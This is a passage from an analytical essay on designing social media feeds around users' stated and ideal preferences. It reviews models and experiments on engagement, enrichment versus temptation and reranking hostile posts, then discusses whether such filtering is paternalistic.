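If gossip were worth 9, she would have to look more than 10 items ahead, because each lecture would make up for less of what she gave up. If her horizon is too short, she accepts the gossip every time and the algorithm never learns that she would rather have lectures.

Now add a button that lets her signal disinterest at a small cost, such as the effort of an extra click. She can identify herself without refusing every gossip item. Let c be the cost of the click, and let k be the time a lecture holds her divided by the time gossip does. The condition becomes:

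Planning horizon > (r<sub>l</sub> − k·r<sub>g</sub> + c)/(r<sub>l</sub> − r<sub>g</sub>)

If the original values hold, a click carries a penalty of 1, and gossip holds her attention twice as long as a lecture, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to (10 − 4 + 1)/2 = 3.5. With a penalty of 4, the click would not help, because the horizon would stay at 5.

But if she pressed the button and went on accepting all the gossip, an algorithm that maximised engagement would still show her gossip, even with exact information about her preferences, because she would stay longer. In this example, lectures become more engaging only when she accepts gossip less than half the time. Maximising engagement could explain why people who press "show less" on real platforms sometimes see no change, but so could a poor guess about what they disliked.

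The model is purely theoretical. It assumes that users know what each kind of item is worth to them and that the algorithm is built with accurate information about how each type of user behaves. Real users have to find out both what they value and how the feed responds. A system that ranks by users' stated goals would spare them from having to train the feed through their behavior, although they would still have to state those goals well.

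### What the large platforms now offer

In December 2025, Instagram introduced a control called "Your Algorithm" for Reels, its short videos. Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025) describes an AI-written summary of the user's interests and a list of topics. Users can boost or mute these topics and add new ones. According to MediaPost's *Instagram Enables More User Control Over Reels Feed*, all American users have the control and can also name topics they never want to see. Search Engine Land notes that TikTok's Manage Topics tool offers generic categories such as travel and current affairs, while Instagram builds its list from each person's recent activity.

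Meta, which owns Instagram, has also introduced written requests on Threads, its text-based network. Bang Premier's *Instagram to provide users with more control over Reels algorithm* reported the plan for users to tag a post "dear algo" and say what they wanted more or less of. Meta's *User Control* now lists "Dear Algo" and "Your Algorithm" as ways for people to shape what they see by entering topics. It also lists custom feeds on Threads for chosen topics or people. X may go further, since Elon Musk has promised that users will be able to adjust their feeds by asking its chatbot, Grok.

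A topic list works well for a user who wants "more statistics", but much less well for one who wants "fewer arguments", because people argue about everything. A written request can express the second wish, but the system can only follow it if it can recognise an argument.

A company's description of a control is not evidence that the control works. Outsiders could test it by creating pairs of new accounts that behave identically, muting a topic on one account in each pair, and counting how often the topic appears on each. They could then have the accounts linger on the muted topic whenever it appeared, to see whether muting or lingering has more influence on the feed. Repeating the count after a month would show whether the effect lasts.

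There is some reason to be suspicious of platforms' own controls. A few of Bonsai's participants complained that Twitter and Bluesky had kept showing them things they had asked to see less of, although they were recalling older controls. El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that few people use and that barely change the feed. Social Media Today observes that recommended Reels drive Instagram's gains in engagement, so letting people choose their own topics could reduce how much they watch.

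### Will people use the controls?

Even a control that does what users ask can't help those who never open it. Brown quotes a 2022 review by Jonathan Stray and colleagues, which found that many users "simply don't see the value in engaging with" the controls they have, so most people don't adjust their feeds. A trade journalist at Social Media Today expects the same of Instagram's new control, though this is opinion rather than measurement.

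Brown replies that the finding applies only to the controls platforms had at the time, such as "See fewer posts like this", and that people might make more use of a system they could talk to. This is reasonable, since people have little reason to use a control that seems to do nothing. Bonsai also made building a feed much easier. One experienced participant said it took five minutes to get a nearly finished feed that would probably have taken hours with other tools.

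But the newer systems don't remove the problem. When Goyal and colleagues gave ten participants every control, nine still used the simple buttons, and only four wrote a request in ordinary language. Five said that curating a feed conflicted with their reasons for opening one. All ten had volunteered for a paid study about controlling feeds, so the general public would probably use the controls less.

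Even people who rarely use these controls could benefit every day from a goal they stated once. Seven of Goyal and colleagues' participants expected to open their list of preferences only every week or two. Platforms could also ask about goals when people join, so that they don't have to find a settings page. The better measure of uptake is therefore how many people have an active goal that they still agree with. It should not count someone who stated a goal two years ago and has forgotten about it.

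### Moving the ranking off the platform

Because platforms earn more when users watch more, some writers would have someone else rank the posts. Brown describes the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's 2021 proposal for "middleware", outside services that would filter or rank the posts on a user's existing accounts. A user might choose a service offered by a coalition of universities that vouched for its news sources. She could then state her goal to a service that gained nothing from keeping her on the app.

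Bluesky already works partly this way. Popowski and colleagues report that its users can choose from tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users each. Bonsai runs on an outside server, and its feeds appear as options in the Bluesky app. But Bonsai's designers couldn't put their controls inside the app, so people had to leave the feed to change it. They chose Bluesky because most large platforms don't give outsiders the access that such a service needs. Middleware for Instagram or TikTok would require those companies' cooperation or a law that compelled it.

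Bonsai uses a large language model to judge every post, which El Malki and colleagues think is too slow and expensive for a large platform. They suggest using language models to set and refine the goals, and cheaper models for most of the ranking.

The philosophers Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar propose a personal assistant, built on a language model, to act as an "attention guardian". As Brown describes it, the assistant could be part of a computer's operating system, learn what kind of experience the user wants, and bring her suitable content without her having to log in to social media. It could also apply a goal such as "fewer arguments" to every app she uses.

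An assistant could ask a user what she wants, whereas the browser plug-in in Kleinberg and colleagues' paper could use only her activity. But the assistant would also know a great deal about her, and she would have to trust whoever built it. One of Bonsai's participants wanted the code to be public for this reason, and another was sceptical because they didn't know which model Bonsai used. Even if the assistant were independent of the platform, a developer who earned money from advertisers or from the publishers it recommended would have an incentive to misinterpret her goals.

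## Feeds that predict what people would ideally want to see

An aspirational feed ranks items by a prediction of what the user would ideally want to see. The platform asks people about a sample of items, trains a model on their answers and applies it to everything else. Someone who has never written down a goal such as "more learning" can often still say whether she would ideally watch a particular video. If she says yes to a regression tutorial and a lecture on opinion polls but no to a gossip video, the model can extend that pattern to thousands of videos that nobody has asked her about.

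She doesn't have to state a goal, but that also means she can't read and correct it. The model might infer from those two answers that she likes people who stand at whiteboards, and she would have no list of rules to check for the mistake.

### Recommending for a "better self"

Ekstrand and Willemsen made an early case for such feeds in *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (2016). They objected that designers of recommender systems tended to ignore what users said when it conflicted with what users did. If the conflict arises because a user doesn't understand her own desires, a system that follows her behaviour will recommend well. But she may instead be unhappy with her behaviour and want to change it, in which case the system will reinforce it. Ekstrand and Willemsen wanted recommenders to support people's "better selves". They recalled a 2014 talk in which Neil Hunt of Netflix pointed out that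 the company's main measure, people watching films, couldn't distinguish someone who was getting value from the service from someone who was addicted to it.

Some of their suggestions came from research on how people change their habits. Someone who is preparing to change may need a plan, while someone who has already changed mostly needs the system to avoid anything that might set her back. For example, a feed should not notify a user about a lively thread when she has stayed out of arguments for three months. They also described an energy-saving recommender that orders measures by difficulty, from switching off the lights to buying an efficient washing machine, and suggests the ones within a person's reach. A feed could similarly offer a five-minute lecture on averages before an hour-long one on regression.

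The paper makes an argument but doesn't build or test a system, and it leaves open how an algorithm should represent such goals. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues later argued similarly in *Human bias in algorithm design* that algorithms learn people's "wants" and miss their "shoulds". But they warned against replacing behavioural data altogether with stated preferences, because people often can't explain what they prefer or why. A feed that ranked purely by ideals would also show a tired user news about the economy every evening, even though she always skipped it.

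### Why the most worthwhile item can be the wrong recommendation

A co-author of *Recommendation and Temptation* once ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, by mail from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, turn this experience into a mathematical model. Every item has two values for a given user. Its enrichment, *u*, is how much it gives her of what she really wants. Its temptation, *v*, is its immediate pull. When she decides what to watch, she takes the option with the highest choice score:

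Choice score = λ*u* + (1 − λ)*v*

Here λ is the weight she gives to enrichment when she chooses, from 0 to 1. She also has an outside option (whatever she could do away from the platform), which has its own *u* and *v*.

Anwar and colleagues don't specify what enrichment consists of. It could be stated preferences, long-term benefit or something else, so a hedonist and a desire theorist could both use their model, with different numbers. Like Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the crisps and the salad, their model deals with preferences over items, not second-order preferences.

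As an invented example, suppose λ is 0.25 and the platform can recommend an epic film, a science show or a cat clip. If the user turns the recommendation down, she will either scroll on another app or revise for an exam. Scrolling has *u* = 1 and *v* = 6, for a choice score of 4.75, while revising has *u* = 9 and *v* = 2, for a score of 3.75.

| Recommendation | *u* | *v* | Choice score | Enrichment if she would otherwise scroll | Enrichment if she would otherwise revise |
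|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic film | 10 | 1 | 3.25 | 1 (she scrolls) | 9 (she revises) |
| Science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 6 (she watches) | 6 (she watches) |
| Cat clip | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 2 (she watches) | 2 (she watches) |

On an idle evening, the science show is the best recommendation. The film would be worth more to her if she watched it, but she will turn it down and end up scrolling. A feed that put the most enriching item first would therefore leave her slightly worse off than one that maximized clicks, because even the cat clip is better for her than scrolling. On the evening before an exam, the film is the best recommendation because she will turn it down and go back to her notes, though recommending nothing would work just as well.

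Anwar and colleagues therefore propose recommending the item that leads to the most enrichment on average, counting whatever she does instead if she declines it. The platform usually won't know what she would do instead. If the probability that she would scroll is *s*, the film leads to an average enrichment of 1 × *s* + 9 × (1 − *s*) = 9 − 8*s*, while the science show always leads to 6. The film is the better choice only if *s* is below 0.375, so the platform should be fairly confident that she has something better to do before it recommends a film that would bore her.

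A longer list can also make her worse off. If the platform shows all three items, she picks the cat clip and gets 2. If it removes the clip, she picks the science show and gets 6. In standard theory an extra option does no harm, because a user who doesn't want it can ignore it.

Anwar and colleagues prove that applying the rule one recommendation at a time does at least as well as any longer-range plan in their model, where each item disappears once the user has watched it. If a plan starts with some other item and follows the rule from then on, each of its possible outcomes matches an equally likely outcome of following the rule throughout, in which she gets either the same items in a different order or an item at least as good in place of one of them. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside option she has at each moment. It also assumes that her tastes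 stay fixed, so it does not apply to a user who hopes that science shows will give her a taste for lectures.

### Estimating enrichment and temptation

Platforms can't observe *u* or *v*, so Anwar and colleagues estimate them by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. They assume that choices and ratings both depend on enrichment and temptation, but that ratings depend more on enrichment because people reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it.

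Two different mixtures of the same two quantities are enough to work out both. Say the weight on enrichment is 0.25 when she chooses and 0.75 when she rates. If C is an item's choice score and R is the corresponding score behind her rating, then:

*u* = (3R − C)/2

*v* = (3C − R)/2

The cat clip's choice score of 6.5 and rating score of 3.5 give *u* = 2 and *v* = 8, as in the table. An item must be tempting if people often pick it but rate it poorly, and enriching if they rate it highly but seldom pick it.

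In practice the platform doesn't know the weights either, and it sees which item a user chose but not the scores behind the choice. So the estimation procedure describes every user and item with a few numbers. It adjusts all the numbers together to bring the predicted ratings close to the real ones and to score each chosen item above those the user passed over.

Outside options are harder, because the platform can tell that she left but not what she did next. Anwar and colleagues assume that the choice scores of outside options follow a bell curve, and suggest asking people in short surveys how enriching their time elsewhere is. With P as the probability that she accepts an item, the platform can then calculate:

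Expected enrichment = P × (*u* of the item) + (1 − P) × (average *u* of outside options)

This formula gives a principled way to mix behaviour with stated ideals. Behavioural data helps predict whether she will accept an item, and her considered ratings help measure what it would be worth to her.

It makes the doubtful assumption, though, that an outside option's enrichment is unrelated to its choice score. In the example, she finds the worthwhile alternative harder to choose. Suppose her alternative is equally likely to be scrolling or revising, so that the average *u* is 5. She would choose a documentary with *u* = 7 and a choice score of 4.25 over revising but not over scrolling. The documentary's true value is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4, but the formula gives 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6, about level with the science show. A user could prevent this error by telling the app that she has an exam in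 the morning.

### Simulated users and reconstructed clicks

Anwar and colleagues tested their recommender on 1,000 simulated users and 250 simulated items. The users' weights on enrichment clustered around 0.25 when they chose items and 0.75 when they rated them. The recommender gave users more enrichment than ranking by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks, even when it had to estimate the values from past behaviour. When the platform's items were more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by enrichment, as in the idle evening above. The simulated users chose exactly as the model assumes, so the results show that the method works if the model is right, but not whether real people behave this way.

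The researchers then used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. It does not record which films people passed over, so Anwar and colleagues had to reconstruct the clicks. They took a sample of films, worked out what a ratings-based system would have recommended at each point, and treated a rating of any film outside the sample as choosing an outside option. They also assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone. After fitting the model to this history, they simulated what the same people would have watched under different recommenders. Their recommender again performed best, although no one actually received recommendations from it.

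Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the model suits some services better than others. On YouTube or Netflix, a user sees the title of a recommended lecture and can decide not to watch it. On X or Instagram, she has read a short post almost as soon as she sees it, so she has little chance to decline a quarrel before reading it.

### An experiment with real readers

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built a small aspirational recommender and tested it on people. They first showed 898 participants 52 social media posts that linked to news articles. Participants rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would "actually" want to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. They also said how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later.

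The researchers set aside ten articles that produced large gaps between the two kinds of preference. For each of the ten, they trained one model to predict the actual preference and another to predict the ideal one, using only the "read now" and "save for later" answers about the other 42. The predictions were off by about 25 points on average. Still, the article predicted to rank first was among the person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% by chance.

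In the main experiment, 6,488 new people gave "read now" and "save for later" answers for the 42 articles. Each person was then randomly assigned to receive the article the models predicted they would most actually want, the one the models predicted they would most ideally want, or any one of the ten. Nobody in this group answered the question about ideals, so the system inferred their ideals from their other answers and from the patterns it had found in the first group.

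Both kinds of personalised recommendation did better than a random article on every measure. To compare them with each other, the researchers looked at the 2,504 people for whom the two models had picked different articles:

| Measure (1–7 scale unless stated) | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
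| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People were less keen to read the ideal-preference articles than the actual-preference ones and enjoyed them less, but they felt better off for having read them. The models that predicted ideal preferences were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for example, while those that predicted actual preferences were more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Ten of the researchers' eleven advance predictions were correct. The exception was their prediction that the actual-preference articles would leave people keener to read similar ones,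 where they found no difference.

This is the best direct evidence that a system can predict people's ideals and that people value the results. The sample was large and the predictions were registered in advance, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the design favoured the ideal-preference articles in several ways.

Everyone had to read the recommended article, including those who had said they would rather have one picked at random. On a real feed, most of them would have scrolled past and gained nothing. We can roughly adjust for this by counting the lowest rating as no benefit and multiplying the points above it by the share who chose to read. For feeling better off, the ideal-preference article scores 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 and the actual-preference article 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14, which is nearly a tie. For time well spent, the actual-preference article scores higher, 1.49 to 1.30. The calculation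 is crude because people who chose an article probably got more out of it than those who didn't, but it suggests that much of the ideal-preference article's advantage could vanish if people were free to decline, as Anwar and colleagues' model would predict.

The rival recommender was also weak. When the researchers checked the models on the first group, the two recommended articles differed by about 15 points in how much people ideally wanted to read them, but by only about 4 points in how much they actually wanted to. A large platform could find far more tempting articles, so the loss of clicks would probably be greater in practice. The benefits might be greater too, since a better model could find articles closer to people's ideals.

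Personalised picks raised actual preference by 6.6 points over giving everybody the most popular article, but raised ideal preference by only 3.2. Perhaps people's ideals are harder to predict, or perhaps they are similar from person to person, and most people think they ought to read about personal finance. If they are similar, a hand-picked list of worthwhile articles would do nearly as well as an aspirational feed.

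Participants read one article, chosen from ten, in one sitting. Feeling better off right after reading financial advice doesn't necessarily mean being better off later, and the study can't show whether people would keep using a service they enjoyed less. Participants' willingness to pay was hypothetical, and the difference was 35 cents a month.

Khambatta and colleagues describe an ideal preference as one that a person wants to have, which would make it second-order. Their survey question is less exact, because someone who says she would ideally read an article on pensions may wish she found pensions interesting, or she may want to read it but not have the time.

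One result bears on the second-order wish. Among people who had not chosen their article, those who read an ideal-preference one rated themselves about a quarter of a point more likely to read similar articles in future. Someone who wanted to acquire a taste for lectures would hope to see this. But the researchers hadn't predicted it, the evidence that these readers differed from the others was borderline, and stating an intention after one article doesn't show that a reader has acquired a new taste.

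### Ranking tweets by what people say they want

Articles about personal finance may help a user who wants to learn more. For a user who wants fewer arguments, the closest evidence comes from Twitter (now X). In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users several questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

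Overall, people valued Twitter's selection slightly more than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they valued it less, by 0.18. The tweets it selected also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). They left readers angrier but also a little happier, so the ranking seems to have favoured strong feeling in general.

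Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same tweets, about twenty per person. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This timeline contained less anger and partisan hostility than Twitter's, and its tweets had made people feel happier.

However, hostility fell almost entirely because people saw fewer tweets by their opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers largely avoided this problem by giving priority to tweets without hostility when several had the same score, which happens often because there are only three possible scores. The revised timeline had much less hostility to the other side and didn't show people more tweets from their own.

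This comparison favors ranking by stated preference because it used people's answers about the very tweets it ranked, which every platform would have to predict. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that many companies already make some use of predicted survey answers about individual posts in ranking, and that this can help retain users. The comparison was also exploratory, and nobody used the third timeline. That timeline drew on only twenty tweets, half of them selected for engagement, so it had few civil tweets from opponents. Finally, wanting to see tweets like a given one is a first-order preference, so a user who loves a fight but wishes she didn't could truthfully say she wants to see combative tweets.

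A platform could ask people about their basic values rather than about individual posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, measured how strongly 715 American users of X held each of 19 basic values, such as caring for others, tradition and protecting nature, and used a language model to identify the values that posts expressed. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Of these posts, the ones that X's ranking promoted tended to express values that people held less strongly, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans.

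Likes and reposts matched people's values too, but replies did so much less, and Democrats' replies ran slightly against their values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that X, which gives replies a heavy weight, then shows them more such posts. They haven't tested this explanation, and their data on individual behaviour are limited to 961 actions by 149 people. Still, the pattern suggests that even before running any surveys, a platform could get closer to what people care about by learning more from their likes and reposts and less from their replies, though this won't help users who repost quarrels they enjoy.

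### Field trials that moved hostile posts

Other researchers have changed what people see on live feeds without the platforms' permission. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did this on X for ten days in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). They assigned participants to groups and, depending on the group, moved posts up or down if they expressed hostility to the other party or attitudes such as support for political violence or undemocratic practices. Participants rated their feelings about the opposing party before and after, and the trial shifted those feelings by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Milli and colleagues note that moving hostile posts down didn't reduce how much people liked and shared.

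*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much longer trial, which ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers recruited 9,386 Americans who agreed to install a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some participants kept their normal feeds, and the researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of five new rankings.

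The algorithm closest to "fewer arguments" scored each post on qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and subtracted a score for insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage. It reduced hostility between the parties by 0.042 standard deviations, and people reported no clear change in their experience of the platforms. A version that only rewarded the good qualities had no clear effect on hostility, although the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

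Another ranking added posts from credible news sources until they made up as much as 15% of the feed. It reduced hostility by a similar amount, but people's experience got worse, and after six months they showed no measurable advantage over anyone else in their knowledge of the news. This is a discouraging result for designing feeds for users who want to learn more.

Across all five rankings, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. People reported slightly worse experiences on average, and their wellbeing didn't measurably change. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit and rose by 19 on X, so the rankings barely helped people who wanted to scroll less. The average effect on hostility was one of ten main outcomes, and at the study's significance threshold, one false positive among ten would not be very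 surprising. The finding is more credible because all five estimates were in the same direction and earlier trials found effects of a similar size. The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a change to the platforms themselves could have a larger effect.

The users in these trials had not asked for the changes. Piccardi and colleagues assigned people to see more or fewer hostile posts, regardless of their preferences. Stray and colleagues chose two of the rankings themselves and three through a competition with expert judges. Their participants consented to the experiment but didn't know which ranking they had. All five rankings aimed at outcomes the researchers considered good for society, and participants who enjoyed political fights and were happy to enjoy them were treated the same as those who wanted to be rid of them.

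This may help to explain why people's experience worsened. Stray and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point out that the two rankings responsible, the one that added news and another that showed politically surprising posts, could have displaced posts that participants valued. The analysis didn't separate people by what they had wanted, so the averages may also hide opposite effects on different groups. Researchers testing an aspirational feed would need to ask people beforehand whether they wanted fewer arguments, and whether they wished they enjoyed arguments less, and then randomly assign the new ranking within each group. If the ranking helped those who wanted the change and harmed the others, the platform would have good reason to offer it only to people who ask.

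## Is filtering by second-order preferences paternalistic?

Few people would call a platform paternalistic for hiding arguments from users who ask it to. But most users never open the filter controls, so a platform that wants to help them has to act on survey answers or its own predictions. It would then be steering people for their own good without being asked, and its defenders need to explain why this isn't paternalism or why it is an acceptable kind.

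### Correcting means and overriding ends

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), Gerald Dworkin proposes that one party acts paternalistically towards another when three conditions hold:

- The act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- She has not consented to it.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve her welfare, or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

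By this definition, a feed that ranks posts purely to earn money isn't paternalistic, though it may have other faults. A filter that serves second-order preferences for the user's sake meets the condition about reasons, which explicitly mentions her values. A defence of the filter therefore has to show that it doesn't interfere with her or that she has agreed to it, not just that it follows her own values.

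Dworkin distinguishes a lack of consent from a refusal. Someone who doesn't know what is happening to her has neither agreed nor objected, and a user whose feed changes without notice is in the same position.

Interference is harder to judge, since a filter that ranks quarrels lower doesn't forbid anything. Dworkin asks why moving the food around in a cafeteria should count as paternalism. He also suggests choosing a definition to suit the problem, and for feeds a broader one is more useful. *Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe, 2023) counts interference with a person's decision-making as paternalism, as well as limits on her liberty. A feed can interfere with decision-making without blocking any posts, because people mostly choose from what they see first.

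Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalists, who would correct the means people use, from strong paternalists, who would override their ends as well. A weak paternalist would make a motorist who prefers safety to convenience wear a seatbelt, but only a strong paternalist would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet if he prefers the wind in his hair to safety.

Second-order preferences fit this distinction badly. If a user who wants to learn statistics clicks on "Regression in ten minutes" and gets an advertisement, a filter that removes the video corrects her means. But a user who watches gossip and wishes she preferred lectures wants the gossip for its own sake, so a filter that puts lectures first favours one of her ends over another. Ben-Moshe would call this internal paternalism, in which someone's current judgment is mistaken by a standard within her own outlook, such as that of her "true"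 or "ideal" self. It may be easier to justify than imposing an outsider's standard, but Ben-Moshe still classes it as paternalism.

### Four ways to hide arguments

The case that such a filter is not paternalistic can be put in three premises and a conclusion:

1. The standard comes from the user.
2. The filter only helps her meet it.
3. Helping someone meet her own standard does not override her judgment.
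4. So the filter is not paternalistic.

Suppose a user wishes she enjoyed arguments less. Four filters could hide them from her, and the premises become less plausible as the platform relies more on its own judgment.

The simplest is a switch that she turns on herself and can turn off with a tap, and all three premises hold for it. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, calls a GPS device paternalistic about means, because its directions are supposed to be better than the driver's own judgment about how to reach the place she has chosen. Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, replies that road atlases, mechanics and chefs would then be paternalistic too, and the word would lose any useful meaning. Sugden seems right, since a driver who asks for directions has agreed to receive them. But the designer of a switch could still abuse it. If he stretched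 "arguments" to cover all political news because he thought politics was bad for her, the filter would no longer help her meet her own standard.

A lock she can't lift until tomorrow is a harder case. It supports her judgment if she is only tempted, but overrides it if she has changed her mind since setting the lock, and then the third premise fails.

Even so, a platform that enforces the lock may not be acting paternalistically. If a woman asks a friend to keep her car keys for the evening, he can do so without having any opinion about what is good for her. He is keeping a promise, and a platform can do the same. A cap on the length of locks is more paternalistic than the lock. If a user wants to block arguments for ten years and the platform refuses for her own good, it is overriding her choice. The refusal has a respectable precedent in John Stuart Mill's argument against letting people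 sell themselves into slavery. As Dworkin presents it, the argument justifies restricting a person's autonomy now to protect it later.

The next filter is a default based on a survey. In March the user says she would ideally see fewer arguments, and in April the platform starts ranking them lower without telling her. The standard is still roughly hers, but the second premise fails, because answering a question isn't the same as giving an instruction. A dinner guest who says she would like to eat less sugar hasn't asked her host to hide the dessert. The user may want to reduce the arguments herself or wait until the election is over, or she may have meant only the nastiest ones, but the platform has made these choices for her.

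Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain what could be wrong with this even if she likes the result. They separate a person's right to be treated as capable of running her own life from the question of whether her actions express who she is. Nudging her towards her own preferences may seem to respect that right, since nobody deceives her, but it is less clear that her actions then express who she is. If she reads fewer quarrels in April because of a change she knows nothing about, she is partly lucky to be acting on desires she endorses, rather like Frankfurt's willing addict.

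Finally, the platform could guess what she would endorse. She has never answered a survey, but the system predicts from her behaviour and other people's answers that she would want fewer arguments if she thought about it. This puts even the first premise in doubt, because the standard comes from a model of how she would reflect, and she may never have reflected that way.

The platform might reply that its user would have agreed if asked. Dworkin describes a similar justification for seatbelt laws, that people would accept them if they accounted for their tendency to discount future benefits. This argument is most persuasive when the person can't be asked, as when a doctor treats an unconscious patient. A platform can ask its user, so it has little excuse for assuming her agreement.

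### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known attempt to reconcile steering people's choices with respecting their judgment. In *Nudge* (2008), they recommended changing how options are presented while leaving people free to choose any of them. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan and let them opt out. They aimed to make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

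Sunstein says this phrase was never meant to answer the charge of paternalism, though critics have read it that way. He and Thaler accept a mild form of paternalism and use the criterion to limit it. On this view, a platform could admit that its default was paternalistic and defend it on the ground that users judged themselves better off.

The criterion is easy to apply when people already know what they want. One of Sunstein's invented characters has heart disease and tends to forget his pills, so he is glad when his doctor sends reminders. The criterion also works for many self-control problems. Another character, who smokes and wishes he had never started, quits after the government puts graphic pictures on cigarette packets. Sunstein describes such a person as both a planner with second-order preferences and a doer with first-order ones, and the nudge strengthens the planner. A user who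 wants to argue less, and is glad of a filter both before and after using it, is in much the same situation.

Sugden agrees that the criterion makes sense in these cases but doubts that they are common. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had some issue of self-control. Sugden objects that the question covered every area of life and any issue "large or small", and that it opened with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrict their own choices. He cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, who locked their accounts with a "panic button" about 3,000 times a week. That is roughly 0.1% of users a week, or at most about 6% over a year, if nobody locked an account twice. This figure probably misses many people who have a problem but don't press the button, so the true share likely lies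 between the two measures.

The criterion gives much less guidance when the nudge itself shapes what people want. Sunstein imagines a woman who prefers a cheap, basic health plan when she is enrolled in it by default, but would prefer an expensive, comprehensive plan if that were the default. He concedes that the criterion approves both defaults. Similarly, a user with no settled view about arguments might be content with either a calm feed or a combative one, whichever she gets. In such cases, he thinks designers have to investigate people's welfare directly or find out what informed people pick when they choose actively. The criterion still rules out any feed that the user ends up disliking.

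Sugden replies that her contentment may be too brief to rule anything out. Another of Sunstein's characters agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. Sugden imagines that the patient reads a website stressing the risks shortly before surgery and wishes he had refused. His judgment about what makes him better off depends on how he is thinking about the options, so the doctor can't use it to decide how to present them. A user may likewise approve of her calm feed on Sunday morning and find it dull during a televised debate.

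### Is there a true preference beneath the mistakes?

Behavioural economists often handle such conflicts by trying to work out what a person would choose with full attention and information, sound reasoning and self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists explain the shell's errors in detail but offer no psychological account of how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

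Infante and colleagues test the idea on Joe, who takes cake or fruit from a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, but these facts may not determine a single correct choice. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is in front, as Joe does. The cafeteria director therefore can't find out which display Joe "really" prefers by asking what a flawless Joe would pick.

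A system that predicts what a user would endorse on reflection faces the same difficulty. A perfectly informed version of her would know how funny the gossip was and how much the lecture would teach her, but might still have no overall preference between them. The system would rank them anyway, and the platform might wrongly describe that ranking as what she truly wanted.

Conflicting choices also don't show which choice is the mistake. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same. This inconsistency doesn't show that the healthy snack was the right choice.

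Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. If two energy suppliers sell the same product, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has presumably made a mistake. Feeds have similar cases, such as an advertisement disguised as a regression tutorial, and a platform can correct these without any theory of the user's true self.

In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) replies on behalf of purification that it needn't assume an inner agent if we understand rationality as structural, meaning roughly that it concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. This removes the odd psychology, but a user can usually make her attitudes consistent in more than one way. Someone who loves quarrels and wishes she didn't could lose the taste or stop minding it, and consistency alone doesn't determine which of these a filter should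 encourage.

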